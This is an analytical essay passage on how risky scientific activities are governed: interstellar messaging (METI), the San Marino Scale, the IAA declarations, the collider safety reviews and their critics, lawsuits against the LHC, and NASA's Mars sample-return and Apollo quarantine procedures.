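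In *Shouting in the Jungle* (Shuch and Almár, 2007), two members of the SETI community argue that the Sun's radio noise would usually mask our leakage. At a common search wavelength, even an alien astronomer near the closest star would need a dish about 45 kilometres across to separate the Earth from the Sun. Haqq-Misra and colleagues, by contrast, assume a telescope array sharp enough to do this.

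A civilisation that could cross interstellar space could presumably build a very large telescope, so the claim that we are already visible is most plausible for the civilisations that could do us most harm. Whether the claim is true still depends on how far away they are and whether they are looking.

Supporters of METI also point out that the radar beams astronomers use to track asteroids continue into space past their targets. If powerful beams are dangerous, it seems inconsistent to object only to those that carry messages. Critics can reply that asteroid radar protects us from a known danger, and that its beam hits a star only by chance. Kent's objection to the "asteroid test" for colliders, that one risk does not justify adding another, also applies here.

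Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that weak or brief messages should continue, because they add little to the radio signals Earth already leaks. They do not reach a verdict on continuous narrow-band transmissions from a large dish, which would be much easier to detect than television in some parts of the sky. This distinction seems right, and it means the leakage argument cannot justify the kind of message most likely to succeed.

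### The costs of silence

Supporters also argue that staying silent has drawbacks. Douglas Vakoch, a psychologist who studies interstellar messages, has argued that older civilisations may have stopped using radio and may not be sending anything to us. In that case, listening alone would never succeed, and the younger civilisation would have to speak first. Haqq-Misra (2018) sets out this argument in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, along with the hoped-for rewards, from scientific knowledge to membership of a "galactic club".

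David Brin, an American physicist and science-fiction writer, draws the opposite lesson from the quiet sky. In 2006 he asked colleagues, "If advanced aliens are being strangely quiet, should we start yelling?" He suggested that they might know about a danger that we don't. Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio scientist who practised METI himself, joked that SETI must then stand for the Search for Extra-Terrestrial Idiots, since we could not hear sensible civilisations if they all kept quiet.

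Zaitsev's joke makes a fair point about consistency, but it does not show that sending messages is safe. Brin's inference is also weak, because the lack of detected signals has many possible explanations. Civilisations may be rare or short-lived, or may have moved on to a technology we can't detect.

Both sides are comparing possible losses that nobody can measure. The losses would be much clearer if we tried to make the Earth truly silent, because we would have to give up broadcasting, military radar and the radar that tracks asteroids. Haqq-Misra and colleagues take it as a working assumption that the benefits of radio outweigh any risk from leakage. Pausing deliberate messages would mean giving up far less than radio as a whole.

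### Who may take the risk

Some critics argue on grounds of consent that nobody should send a message to extraterrestrials until a body representing the people it could affect has considered it. They reason that a response could affect everyone, that a message cannot be taken back, and that almost none of the people affected have agreed to sending one. This argument does not require them to show that harm is likely.

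Broadcasters never asked permission either, but broadcasting serves purposes that most people accept, and broadcasters are not trying to attract aliens.

A more difficult objection is that no body represents humanity in this way. If every country had to agree, any one of them could block a message forever, which would also impose a choice on people who want contact. This counts against a permanent ban more than against consultation. If a reply would take centuries anyway, consulting people for a decade or two would add little to the delay, and a message sent too soon can't be taken back. The consent argument therefore seems the critics' strongest, although it supports consulting people before sending rather than a permanent ban.

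### Why there is no natural experiment

Television has leaked into space for about 90 years without any visible harm. This resembles the natural-experiment argument for colliders, but a response from almost any star would not have had time to reach us. Because the signal and the reply must each make the trip, a radio reply could have come only from within 45 light years. A spacecraft would have had to start from even closer.

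Drake later estimated that the galaxy has about 10,000 civilisations. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that if these are spread evenly among the stars, the nearest is about 2,500 light years away, so its reply to our first broadcasts would reach us about 5,000 years after we sent them. We would therefore have heard nothing yet, whether those aliens were kind, hostile or absent.

For the same reason, the record sets no upper limit on the risk. The limit for Mars samples came from (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of n clean tests if each carries a danger p. For civilisations too far away for a reply to have arrived, n is zero, and (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 however large p is.

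Even if stray television broadcasts had reached another civilisation without causing harm, they might mislead us about the risk of deliberate messages, because a civilisation might ignore a stray broadcast but answer a direct greeting. Particle colliders don't raise this problem, since two protons collide in the same way whether or not a physicist arranged the collision.

Estimating the risk is no easier. Published values for N range from 1, meaning we are alone in the galaxy, to 10,000 or more. Nobody has any data on f or even knows whether M is positive or negative. Haqq-Misra and colleagues declined to guess. Hawking's comparison with Columbus gives a reason for concern, but all its evidence comes from one species on one planet, where the stronger side could cross the ocean in weeks.

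Haqq-Misra later claimed to prove that the question of whether contact would be harmful is undecidable, meaning that no procedure could answer it before we detect another civilisation. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Haqq-Misra imagines a program that stops if it works out whether contact would be harmful, and argues that asking whether this program stops is the halting problem.

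Haqq-Misra's proof doesn't work. Turing showed that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, but people can often tell for a particular program. Haqq-Misra would have to show that answering the question about aliens would also solve the halting problem for every program, but the paper argues the converse.

The practical claim behind the proof is more plausible, since it is hard to see what evidence could reveal a civilisation's intentions before we have found it. Haqq-Misra concludes that nobody can defend a moratorium on messages as a way of waiting for more information, because it would last until SETI succeeded. That goes too far, because some information would help even before then. If telescopes showed that the planets around a target star were lifeless, sending a message there would be safer but less useful. The earlier paper with colleagues similarly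 suggested that astronomers should learn more about nearby planets before anyone sends powerful messages.

Haqq-Misra then offers three policies:

- Assume that contact would be harmful, and send nothing.
- Assume that it would be beneficial, and send messages when the cost is reasonable.
- Set M to zero, and let anyone who wants to pay for messages send them until somebody detects a civilisation, then stop and discuss what to do.

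The third policy, "preliminary neutrality", is less neutral than its name suggests. Unlike in the dropped-pencil example, people have described specific harms and benefits of contact, and there is no reason to expect them to balance exactly.

### The San Marino Scale

Iván Almár, a Hungarian astronomer, proposed a simpler way to compare transmissions in 2005, at a meeting in San Marino. The San Marino Scale adds two scores:

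San Marino Index = I + C

I is the strength of the signal and C is its character. In *The San Marino Scale* (Almár and Shuch, 2005), the first version, strength was relative to the Earth's own radio noise. The 2007 revision in *Shouting in the Jungle* uses the Sun's instead:

| Points | I: strength compared with the Sun at the same frequency | C: character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About equal | – |
| 1 | 10 times | Beacon with no message, such as radar |
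| 2 | 100 times | Sustained message aimed at nobody in particular |
| 3 | 1,000 times | Signal aimed at chosen stars at a chosen time |
| 4 | 10,000 times | Continuous broadband message |
| 5 | More than 100,000 times | Reply to aliens who do not yet know about us |

The 1974 Arecibo message outshone the Sun by a factor of about 100,000, which earns 5 points, and it was a signal aimed at chosen stars, which earns 3:

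5 + 3 = 8

Shuch and Almar (2007) also scored other transmissions in *Quantifying Past Transmissions Using the San Marino Scale*. According to the blog Centauri Dreams, they gave the Evpatoria messages a 7 and planetary radar a 6.

Shuch and Almár suggested that regulators could ignore scores of 1 or 2, and that scores of 9 or 10 might justify regulation or a temporary moratorium. They suggested judging scores in between case by case. Arecibo, Evpatoria and planetary radar all fall in that middle range, so the scale does not settle what to do about any of them.

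The scale measures only part of the risk, because it covers exposure but not what aliens might do. It is also a rough measure of exposure. Arecibo's message scores two points more than a radar beam of the same strength, although either would reveal that someone here has a transmitter. Adding the scores for strength and character is statistically valid only if the two are independent, but Shuch and Riggs (2008), in *Correcting for Interdependence of Terms in the San Marino Scale*, found a strong negative correlation between them. If strong signals tend to have little content, the totals will cluster in the middle, where the scale gives the least guidance.

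The SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), a non-governmental body of space experts, nevertheless adopted the scale in September 2007 as "an accepted tool for analysis", according to the committee's page, *The San Marino Scale*.

### The declarations of 1989 and 1995

The International Academy of Astronautics had by then spent two decades on rules for contact. Its 1989 *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* is mainly about how scientists should check and announce a discovery. The eighth principle is that nobody should reply to a signal until "appropriate international consultations have taken place". The declaration left the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement.

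The committee drafted that agreement and went further. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), no state should send any communication before consultations, whether or not anyone had detected a signal, and states should refuse to cooperate with senders who ignored the principles. The UN General Assembly would consider deciding itself whether to send a message.

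The accompanying position paper, *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications to Extraterrestrial*, explains that sending a first message raises essentially the same question as sending a reply. The IAA sent the paper to 63 governments in September 1996 because only governments could put the matter before the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space.

In June 2000 the astronomer Jill Tarter presented the paper to that committee in Vienna. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2000) records in one paragraph that the UN's space office would keep a copy "on file for review". One view in the debate was that the issue deserved serious consideration but might not need immediate action. Ernst Fasan, who had helped to arrange the presentation, reported to the International Academy of Astronautics (2000), "we succeeded!"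 He was right, because the academy had asked only for a brief mention in the report and for the UN to take a copy, but getting the draft on file had taken five years.

### The split over first messages

By the mid-2000s the IAA's study group had split into two camps. According to Shuch and Almár, one believed that predators might exist in space and the other expected kindly aliens. Some members wanted a total moratorium on transmissions.

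The group was also revising its rules, and a majority rejected wording that would have called for consultation before first messages as well as replies. Two senior members resigned in protest: Michael Michaud, who had led the drafting of the position paper, and John Billingham, who had chaired the committee when the paper went to governments.

The dispute continued outside the IAA. In February 2015 Brin, Elon Musk and others signed a public statement calling for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone sent a message. The same year, supporters of sending messages founded METI International, with Vakoch as its president.

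### The declarations of 2010 and 2026

The IAA's 2010 declaration, which the SETI Institute reproduces in *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, was shorter than the 1989 text but firmer about replies. Signatories promised not to respond to a confirmed signal without first seeking the "guidance and consent" of a body such as the United Nations. The declaration did not cover messages sent without a signal having been detected. The SETI League (2010), the first organisation to sign, noted that the provisions did not bind scientists or the organisations they represented.

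The current text is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. It states that scientists should cooperate with international consultations about whether to answer a confirmed signal, and that "no reply should be sent" until those consultations have finished. The declaration no longer includes the requirement to seek consent. A footnote states that it "does not address" messages sent before anyone has confirmed a signal.

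That footnote excludes every message described here, because nobody has yet confirmed a signal to reply to. Scientists would be expected to consult the world before replying to aliens, but could aim a powerful transmitter at any star without consulting anyone if they had heard nothing.

In its press release *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search for Extraterrestrial* (2026), the IAA calls for consultation about replies because the decision belongs to all of humanity. That reason applies just as well to a first message. There is still a case for covering only replies, since the declaration is about searching and a confirmed signal would give the consultations something definite to discuss.

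The drafting history suggests that even the rule on replies was hard to agree on. Garrett, Denning and colleagues, who led the revision, report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) that a 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 text and that they then offered softer alternatives. They also decided that organisations would no longer sign the declaration and that it would instead be a collective responsibility of the SETI community. The press release mentions the involvement of more than 350 researchers. Garrett and colleagues sent their last survey to that many people and received 30 replies.

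In *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI, deepfakes* (Cooper, 2026), Michael Garrett, who chairs the committee, predicts that it would advise against replying and says that METI "isn't actually a very useful thing". So the omission does not mean that the committee approves of first messages.

### Legal force and what senders did

None of these texts is law. States are not parties to the IAA's declarations, and nobody enforces them. Bilder calls them "at best, soft law" and found no binding international agreement that specifically covers searching for extraterrestrials or sending them messages. The Outer Space Treaty makes activities in space a matter of international concern, but it does not deal with messages.

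Bilder considered whether the UN should turn the existing principles into a treaty. Much of the drafting is already done, and a treaty would involve countries that have no SETI researchers. But contact seems remote, the UN has more urgent work, and a treaty that few states ratified might weaken the principles. Bilder preferred a non-binding General Assembly resolution, which could also give countries a basis for their own laws.

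Bilder did not want a treaty yet, partly because he thought responsible researchers would probably follow the declarations anyway. That may be true of replies, but it is untested because no one has yet had a signal to answer. Senders of first messages have mostly gone ahead. Haqq-Misra and colleagues found that METI attempts up to 2013 had taken place without significant international consultation. The Evpatoria messages were all sent after the 1995 draft, and two of them were sent after the presentation in Vienna.

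A voluntary declaration works best on people who already agree with it, as do voluntary commitments by AI companies. A single sender can defeat a declaration on messaging extraterrestrials by ignoring it, and one rich enthusiast could afford to do so. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that a century of transmissions to stars within 50 light years would cost several million dollars with a dedicated transmitter.

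The 2015 statement did not stop the senders either. In October 2017 METI International helped send a message from a radar in Norway to Luyten's Star, about 12 light years away. A reply could arrive in 2042 at the earliest.

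## Who carried out the reviews and what courts did when asked to step in

METI International needed nobody's approval to send its message. The colliders and the Mars missions did get formal reviews, but the organisations that wanted to go ahead usually chose the reviewers. Some critics who distrusted the results went to court, where judges rarely reached the question of whether the activity was dangerous.

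### Who sat on the panels

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Ties to the project |
|---|---|---|
| RHIC, 1999 | The laboratory's director | Four physicists from outside the laboratory, one of them leading a RHIC experiment |
| LHC, 2003 | CERN's management | One of the six worked at CERN |
| LHC, 2008 | CERN's management | Four or five of the five worked at CERN |
| Opinion on the 2008 LHC report | CERN's Scientific Policy Committee | Five outside physicists, acting for a committee that advises CERN |
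| Mars samples, 2012 | The European Science Foundation, at ESA's request | Twelve experts from several fields |

To review RHIC, Marburger picked Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Frank Wilczek, whose reply in *Scientific American* had introduced strangelets into the discussion. None of them was on Brookhaven's staff, but Busza led PHOBOS, one of the experiments that would run once RHIC started.

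Dar and colleagues, who assessed RHIC separately, were at CERN, which was also planning to collide heavy nuclei. *The Black Hole Case* therefore remarks that their defence of RHIC was "not necessarily a transatlantic act of selflessness". That seems a little unfair, because they also published the much weaker limit their method gave for CERN's own collisions.

Accounts differ on how many of the five LHC reviewers of 2008 worked at CERN. The title page of the report by Ellis and colleagues lists four in CERN's theory division and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow, while Johnson says all five were in the theory division. The counts differ because the report was revised. According to a footnote in *The Black Hole Case*, the original also listed Tkachev at CERN, and the September 2008 revision removed this. Another 2008 paper also gave CERN as his address, so Johnson's count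 is probably right for when the group did its work.

Mangano was a member of the group and, with Steven Giddings, had written its main source on black holes. Giddings worked in California, but in 2006 CERN had approved him for a visiting post, which he held in 2009.

The president of CERN's council then asked the Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. The committee gave the job to a panel made up of Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft (a Nobel laureate), Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. The committee's four-page report lists only two documents that the panel received, the safety group's report and the paper by Giddings and Mangano. It contains no new calculations, so a reader cannot tell how much of the arithmetic the panel repeated.

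The Mars reviewers were more independent of the project. ESA asked an outside body for a report, which drew on microbiology, laboratory safety and risk analysis as well as space science. The independent panel that checked the spacecraft used outside engineers.

Involving people from several fields can change which risks a project takes seriously. During the Apollo programme, engineers ran NASA's Manned Spaceflight Center, and its managers at first ignored warnings about bringing back microbes from the Moon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Black swans from Mars?* (2023) recounts that academic scientists, the Public Health Service, the Army and others had to press NASA to plan for the danger. As a result, a plan for a small clean room grew into a large laboratory with quarantine quarters for the astronauts. The collider panels, by contrast, consisted entirely of physicists. That made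 sense for questions about strangelets, but it left the panels without a specialist in how safety arguments go wrong.

### The charge of partiality

Kenneth Foster, reviewing Posner's book on catastrophes for *Science* in 2005, wrote that Brookhaven's director had taken an "ethically dubious step". He objected that every member of the panel had a professional interest in seeing the experiments go ahead.

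Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome, made a similar complaint. He had been secretary general of the Pugwash Conferences, which campaign against nuclear weapons. In a 2000 article, he wrote that the RHIC reports sometimes gave him "the impression that they are biased towards allaying fears". He had discussed the subject privately with friends and colleagues, and most seemed to care more about how their words would affect the public than about complete objectivity.

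Physicists had reason to worry about public opinion. In 1993, after spending $2 billion, the US Congress cancelled the half-built Superconducting Supercollider in Texas, which would have been much larger than the LHC. Many physicists lost their jobs, and some of the project's backers partly blamed physicists who had criticised it in public. Mangano told a 2008 conference in Oxford that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". A reviewer who believed this would probably hesitate to publish doubts.

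John Ellis's remark that the LHC reviews were "a foregone conclusion" is the best-known evidence of partiality. To Johnson, it seems to confirm that the research was aimed at a particular result. Ellis may also have said it because he had checked the main argument many times and no longer expected a surprise. Either way, he began with a strong expectation, and people who expect to find nothing tend to stop looking sooner.

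Ellis's conduct after the review is harder to defend, because it is difficult for the same person to weigh an objection fairly and campaign against the people who raised it. He meant his August 2008 talk to give CERN's staff "the ammunition" to persuade others that the LHC was safe. He called its opponents "nuts" and suggested that one of them, Walter Wagner, was suing to make money, although Wagner had asked for an injunction (a court order to stop the work), not damages.

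### Whether only specialists can check

The usual reply is that nobody else could have done the work. Johnson quotes CERN's boast that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. Many of the other half know physicists who do. Sharon Traweek, an anthropologist who studied particle physicists, found a close community whose members wanted to meet those they didn't already know. A rule excluding everyone with a connection to CERN would have excluded nearly everyone who could follow the calculations.

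In his talk slides, *Black Holes at the LHC*, Mangano adds that a journal had reviewed and published the black-hole paper and that CERN's council had endorsed its conclusions. He asks, if a judge wanted to settle the science by listening to experts, "who decides who are the experts?"

Publication did let outsiders find mistakes. Kent, who worked in a department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics and had no part in RHIC, found serious problems in both of its safety studies. So a physicist from a neighbouring field can check this sort of argument, at least when the calculations are public.

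Outsiders had little time to check the two LHC safety documents. The Scientific Policy Committee received them in May 2008, and the council endorsed their conclusions on 20 June. The public saw them only after the committee had approved them, less than three months before the first beam.

The reviewers could also choose which objections to answer. Otto Rössler, a German scientist best known for work on chaos theory, had argued that black holes could grow quickly inside the Earth. CERN's scientists never replied to him formally. Instead, CERN asked Hermann Nicolai, a director at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, for comments. Nicolai found the argument invalid and inconsistent, and CERN posted his comments on a website about its environmental record, not among its pages on safety.

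Giddings and Mangano disputed astrophysicist Rainer Plaga's argument that black holes might evaporate slowly, and complained that he had misquoted them by leaving out the word "or". They did not dispute his other argument, which questioned their assumption about the smallest black holes the LHC could make. According to *The Black Hole Case*, they had still not answered it in 2009.

Other physicists provided some independent review. Plaga had used a model of black holes by Roberto Casadio in Bologna and Benjamin Harms in Alabama. Casadio, Harms and a colleague then published their own analysis, arguing that the LHC posed no danger. Their analysis is better evidence of independence than another endorsement from CERN would have been, because they knew the model well and the safety group had not appointed them.

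The charge of partiality therefore seems right about how CERN and Brookhaven set up their reviews, but much weaker against the black-hole calculation. Giddings and Mangano published every step and did not rely on black holes evaporating. People who only wanted a convenient answer could have stopped much earlier. The first RHIC report, which called a weak bound comfortable, is a better example of the partiality critics feared.

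### Opposing teams, candour and a federal board

Ord and colleagues recommend using two opposing teams, one to argue for safety and one to look for flaws. Kent had already suggested this method. He credited Calogero with describing it and understood it to be common in the study of large disasters.

His reason had more to do with scientific habits than with dishonesty. In ordinary research, physicists often drop an idea that has at best a 1% chance of being right, and they hardly ever pursue a scenario that needs two or three such ideas at once, because science would be very slow if they did. But when the question is whether an experiment could destroy the Earth, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming. An expert who has the knowledge a safety review needs may therefore still be too quick to ignore unlikely possibilities.

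A second team does not help much if it only reads the first team's paperwork. After losing several Mars missions, NASA began in 2000 to have a "Red Team" check spacecraft for errors one last time. Its Genesis probe still crashed in Utah in 2004 because a design error led to the parachute-release switches being installed backwards. NASA's investigation found that the design review, the verification process and the Red Team had all missed the error. Nobody had tested the switches, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and a simple test might have achieved more than another meeting. For a collider, the nearest equivalent to such a test would be a separate calculation that starts from different assumptions.

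An opposing team also needs money and some protection for its members' careers. A young particle physicist who hoped to work at CERN would have had much more to lose than Kent did.

Calogero's call for candour would take almost no resources to follow, but there is no way to enforce it. Colleagues may treat a frank admission of doubt as disloyal, and newspapers may turn it into a headline. A laboratory could make candour easier by asking its reviewers, in writing, to list the weakest points in their argument.

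Posner's proposed federal board would have had more power. It would have covered fields such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, according to the proposal as Mangano quotes it. Posner also favoured science courts made up of lawyers and other policymakers, partly because he expected them to be more impartial than scientists.

They probably would be, but they would still have to ask physicists whether a calculation was correct, so Mangano's question about who chooses the experts would come up again. The advantage of a board is that someone other than the laboratory would choose them. It could appoint both of Kent's teams and publish their disagreements. But an American board would have had no authority over CERN, and the same problem defeated the best-known lawsuit against the LHC.

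### What the courts decided

American courts can stop activities that endanger life. Johnson cites a 1946 case in which a lower court refused to halt coal mining that might have made a railway line subside, and an appeals court reversed the decision. The judges said that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this rule would forbid almost everything, and other courts have often compared costs and probabilities instead.

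| Case | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Cassini launch, federal court in Hawaii, 1997 | No injunction | The estimated costs and probabilities |
| LHC, European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | No emergency order | Refused without a hearing |
| *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, federal court in Hawaii, 2008 | Dismissal | No jurisdiction |
| *Sancho*, federal appeals court, 2010 | Dismissal upheld | No standing |
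| LHC, German Federal Constitutional Court, 2010 | Complaint not accepted | No adequate account of how the harm could happen |

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, the reader who had written to *Scientific American* about RHIC, sued in Hawaii to halt American work on the LHC. They cited the dangers of black holes, strangelets, magnetic monopoles, an explosion of the liquid helium and the collapse of empty space.

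The plaintiffs relied partly on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. The United States was only an observer on CERN's council and had paid about $531 million towards the LHC, which cost $5.84 billion according to evidence in the case. The judge ruled that this 9% share did not make the LHC a major federal action, so the court lacked jurisdiction, the legal power to decide the case. She added that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists".

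The appeals court upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs had no standing. To sue in federal court, a person must show a real injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm was not enough. The US government also did not control CERN, so its failure to write an environmental study could not cause the destruction the plaintiffs feared.

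The rule about injury is a poor fit for this kind of danger. A court can wait until a factory has polluted a river before it hears a complaint, but nobody would be left to sue if the planet were destroyed. The point about control is more convincing, because an order against the US government would not have stopped the machine in Geneva.

Opponents in Europe faced a different obstacle, because CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France protect it from those countries' courts. Rössler and others asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order in August 2008, and the court quickly refused. In Germany, a woman asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make her government act against the experiments. The court declined to hear her complaint. It said that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and that she had to explain how the experiments might cause the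 harm she feared, even if that harm was the destruction of the Earth.

This came closest to a ruling on the substance. The demand for an explanation is reasonable, and it resembles the test for which scenarios deserve a scientific review. But it is hard for a private citizen to meet, because they have to answer the objections of thousands of physicists before a judge will question any of them.

The case against Cassini, a NASA probe to Saturn powered by 32.8 kilograms of plutonium, got further. Opponents feared that an accident at launch, or a navigation error later, would spread the plutonium and cause cancers. The court refused to stop the launch, using estimates of the probabilities and costs. It could do this because NASA was an American agency, rockets had failed before and scientists knew something about what plutonium does to people. A judge considering the LHC would have had no such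 figures, since CERN had decided not to publish any probability of disaster.

### Johnson's method for judges

Johnson thinks courts should be willing to hear such cases, and proposes a way for a judge who cannot follow the physics to decide them. The judge would consider how far to trust the judgement of the people who made the safety argument, given the culture of their organisation, the norms of their profession, and who has power over whom.

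The judge would then look at how complicated the argument is. Bias could not persuade a physicist that 2 + 2 = 5, but a long argument requires many choices of data and assumptions, and bias can affect each one. Finally, the judge could compare what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks.

Johnson's example of this comparison is Lisa Randall, a particle physicist who called the risk of dangerous black holes at the LHC "essentially nonexistent". Writing about the 2008 financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that unlikely events need attention if they could do enough damage. She acknowledged the tension and admitted she did not quite know how to resolve it. Similarly, Stephen Hawking called the LHC "absolutely safe" but had written that today's physics might one day look ridiculous.

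Applying the method to the LHC gives several reasons for doubt. The reviewers had careers at stake, and their argument was long and involved many judgements about models and assumptions. CERN also instructed officials to describe the risk as zero, which is another bad sign.

These facts would have been the same whether or not the collider was safe. Almost any large experiment at the edge of physics has a small community of experts, expensive equipment and a complicated safety argument, so a judge who stopped a project on these grounds alone would have to stop most of them. The method also leaves out the calculation itself, which contains the best evidence of good faith. Giddings and Mangano repeatedly chose assumptions that made it harder to show the collider was safe, but a judge would need some help with the physics to see this.

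The comparison between risks has a similar weakness. It is useful for finding questions to put to a witness, but not for answering them. Hawking could expect a new theory to replace today's physics and still trust today's physics for collisions that cosmic rays have been causing for billions of years. Randall's two opinions may also be consistent, if the LHC's reviewers looked for unlikely events more carefully than the bankers did.

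A simple argument leaves less room for bias, but it is not always safer, because it can rest on a shared assumption that is wrong. Calogero, who strongly criticized the strangelet reports, accepted the RHIC panel's short calculation about black holes because it was "simple, hence quite reliable". The calculation was reliable enough for RHIC, but not for the panel's forecast about later colliders.

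The method therefore seems better suited to deciding whether a project needs another review than whether it should stop. Before the LHC started, a judge with jurisdiction could reasonably have ordered CERN to pay for an opposing team and wait for its report. A trial already provides something similar, because each side calls its own experts and questions the other's, but this would work only if critics could find qualified witnesses willing to appear.

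### NASA's environmental statement for Mars samples

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) did not apply to the LHC, but it did apply to NASA's plan to bring back samples from Mars. NASA had to prepare an environmental impact statement, publish a draft and invite comments, whether or not anyone sued. NASA's *NEPA* page says that the Air Force, the Army, the Department of Agriculture and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would cooperate on the statement. Their involvement brought in more kinds of expertise than any of the collider reviews had.

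NASA's *National Environmental Policy Act; Mars Sample Return Campaign* (2022) announced the draft and a series of public meetings. People had 45 days to respond, from 4 November to 19 December. The space journalist Leonard David reports that nearly 75 comments came in, many of them opposing bringing the samples to Earth.

One commenter accused NASA and ESA of putting the curiosity of a few scientists above everyone else's right to live safely. Critics of METI make much the same argument about consent. The seventy-five comments came from a very small fraction of the people who would share the risk, most of whom live outside the United States.

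Chester Everline, a systems engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, objected that the draft repeatedly described the surface of Mars as too harsh for life. He pointed out that scientists agreed on this but nobody had measured it. He wrote that because we know almost nothing about how Martian material might affect life on Earth, we can "neither rule it out nor completely protect our planet". He could put this on the public record without the mission's managers appointing him to a panel.

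When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked how NASA was preparing for unlikely disasters, Nick Benardini, the agency's planetary protection officer, said that its risk assessments had "a lot of that complexity built in". This is a fair answer about the spacecraft, but it does not address Everline's point, because no engineering assessment can establish the probability that a Martian organism would be harmful.

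NASA said the statement compared flying the mission with taking no action. Barry DiGregorio, who founded a group that opposes the return of Mars samples, wanted scientists to examine the samples on a space station or a Moon base first. NASA and many academic scientists replied that some of the necessary instruments are too big. A virologist who advises NASA said the best electron microscopes for finding viruses are 20 feet tall and cost $20 million.

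NASA's *National Environmental Policy Act; Mars Sample Return Campaign* (2023) announced the final statement on 25 May, about five months after comments closed. Under the law, an agency must study the effects of its plans and consider public comments, but it need not choose the safest option. NASA could therefore have gone ahead despite every objection, as long as it had considered them properly. It eventually dropped the plan because of the cost.

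## How well the verdicts and the institutions held up

None of the feared disasters has happened. This is only weak evidence that the reviewers were right, because a careless review of a harmless activity would also end without a disaster. Judging a review therefore means checking separately whether the feared event happened, whether the safety argument survived scrutiny, whether people followed the procedure they had agreed on, and whether the public trusted the result.

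### The colliders' operating record

RHIC ran from the summer of 2000 until 6 February 2026. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026) counts 25 runs with ten kinds of nucleus. In the last run, one detector recorded 40 billion gold collisions, a fifth of the number the safety panel had expected over ten years. Brookhaven will use one of RHIC's two rings in a new machine that collides electrons with nuclei.

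Shortly after the LHC's launch in 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units. Johnson recounts that the accident ripped magnets from their floor bolts and released six tons of helium within minutes. CERN at first called it a leak, although the physicist Sean Carroll thought "explosion" was more accurate. The accident shows that the laboratory could miss an ordinary fault, though it has no bearing on the claims about black holes.

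LHC collisions began in 2009. According to CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026), the last proton collisions before a four-year shutdown were on 16 May 2026, and the last lead collisions were on 14 June. In the third run alone, about 4 × 10¹⁶ proton collisions occurred in each of the two largest detectors, at an energy of 13.6 TeV, slightly below the 14 TeV used in the safety reviews.

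A quiet record like this can rule out large risks but not small ones. Suppose that in 2000 someone was undecided between two views of RHIC: that it carried no risk, or that each run had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth. On the one-in-a-million view, the chance of 25 quiet runs was:

(1 − 10⁻⁶)²⁵ ≈ 0.999975

On the no-risk view, it was 1. Bayes' rule weights each view by how well it predicted what happened, so the probability of the no-risk view is now:

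0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.999975) ≈ 0.500006

It has risen from 50% to 50.0006%. After a quarter of a century, this person should be almost exactly as undecided as before.

If each run had instead carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of 25 runs without one would have been only about 7%. The record is decent evidence against a risk that large, though some would discount it because nobody would be left to record a disaster. But the serious critics worried about much smaller risks.

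Counting collisions instead of runs does not help much. By the same rule as for clean Mars subsamples, n quiet collisions give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the risk per collision. The upgraded LHC aims for around six times the data collected so far, or roughly 6n collisions:

6n × 3/n = 18

A limit of 18 expected disasters is too high to rule one out, so the case for running the upgraded machine still depends on the white dwarf argument and the others made before 2009.

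The Earth's survival is weak evidence that colliders don't make dangerous black holes, because a trapped black hole might grow so slowly that one made in 2010 could have gone unnoticed. Detector data are better evidence. RHIC's counts of ordinary nuclei and the lack of any sign of unusually strong gravity at the LHC both bear directly on how a disaster might start.

### Arguments that changed while the verdict stayed the same

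The verdict that the colliders were safe still stands, but physicists no longer rely mainly on two of the arguments for it, the RHIC panel's cosmic-ray bounds and the evaporation of black holes. Johnson sees the changes in the LHC safety argument as a possible sign of partiality. Ordinary scientific correction seems a better explanation, since the 2008 argument required assuming much less than the one it replaced.

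It is harder to say whether the laboratories followed their procedures, because they had hardly any rules for this kind of danger.

### The Apollo quarantine

NASA had detailed rules for the Moon landings but broke many of them. Its Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston was supposed to isolate the astronauts and their rocks. An Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, set up in 1966, was supposed to protect the public. It included representatives of the Public Health Service, the departments of Agriculture and the Interior, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA.

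Carter (2001), in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, explains that the committee had little power. The regulatory agencies refused to let NASA call it "advisory", but in August 1967 they agreed to take no action that might affect the Moon programme unless the committee was unanimous, which gave NASA a veto. NASA promised to consult the committee before weakening containment, except when it considered the change necessary for the mission's safety.

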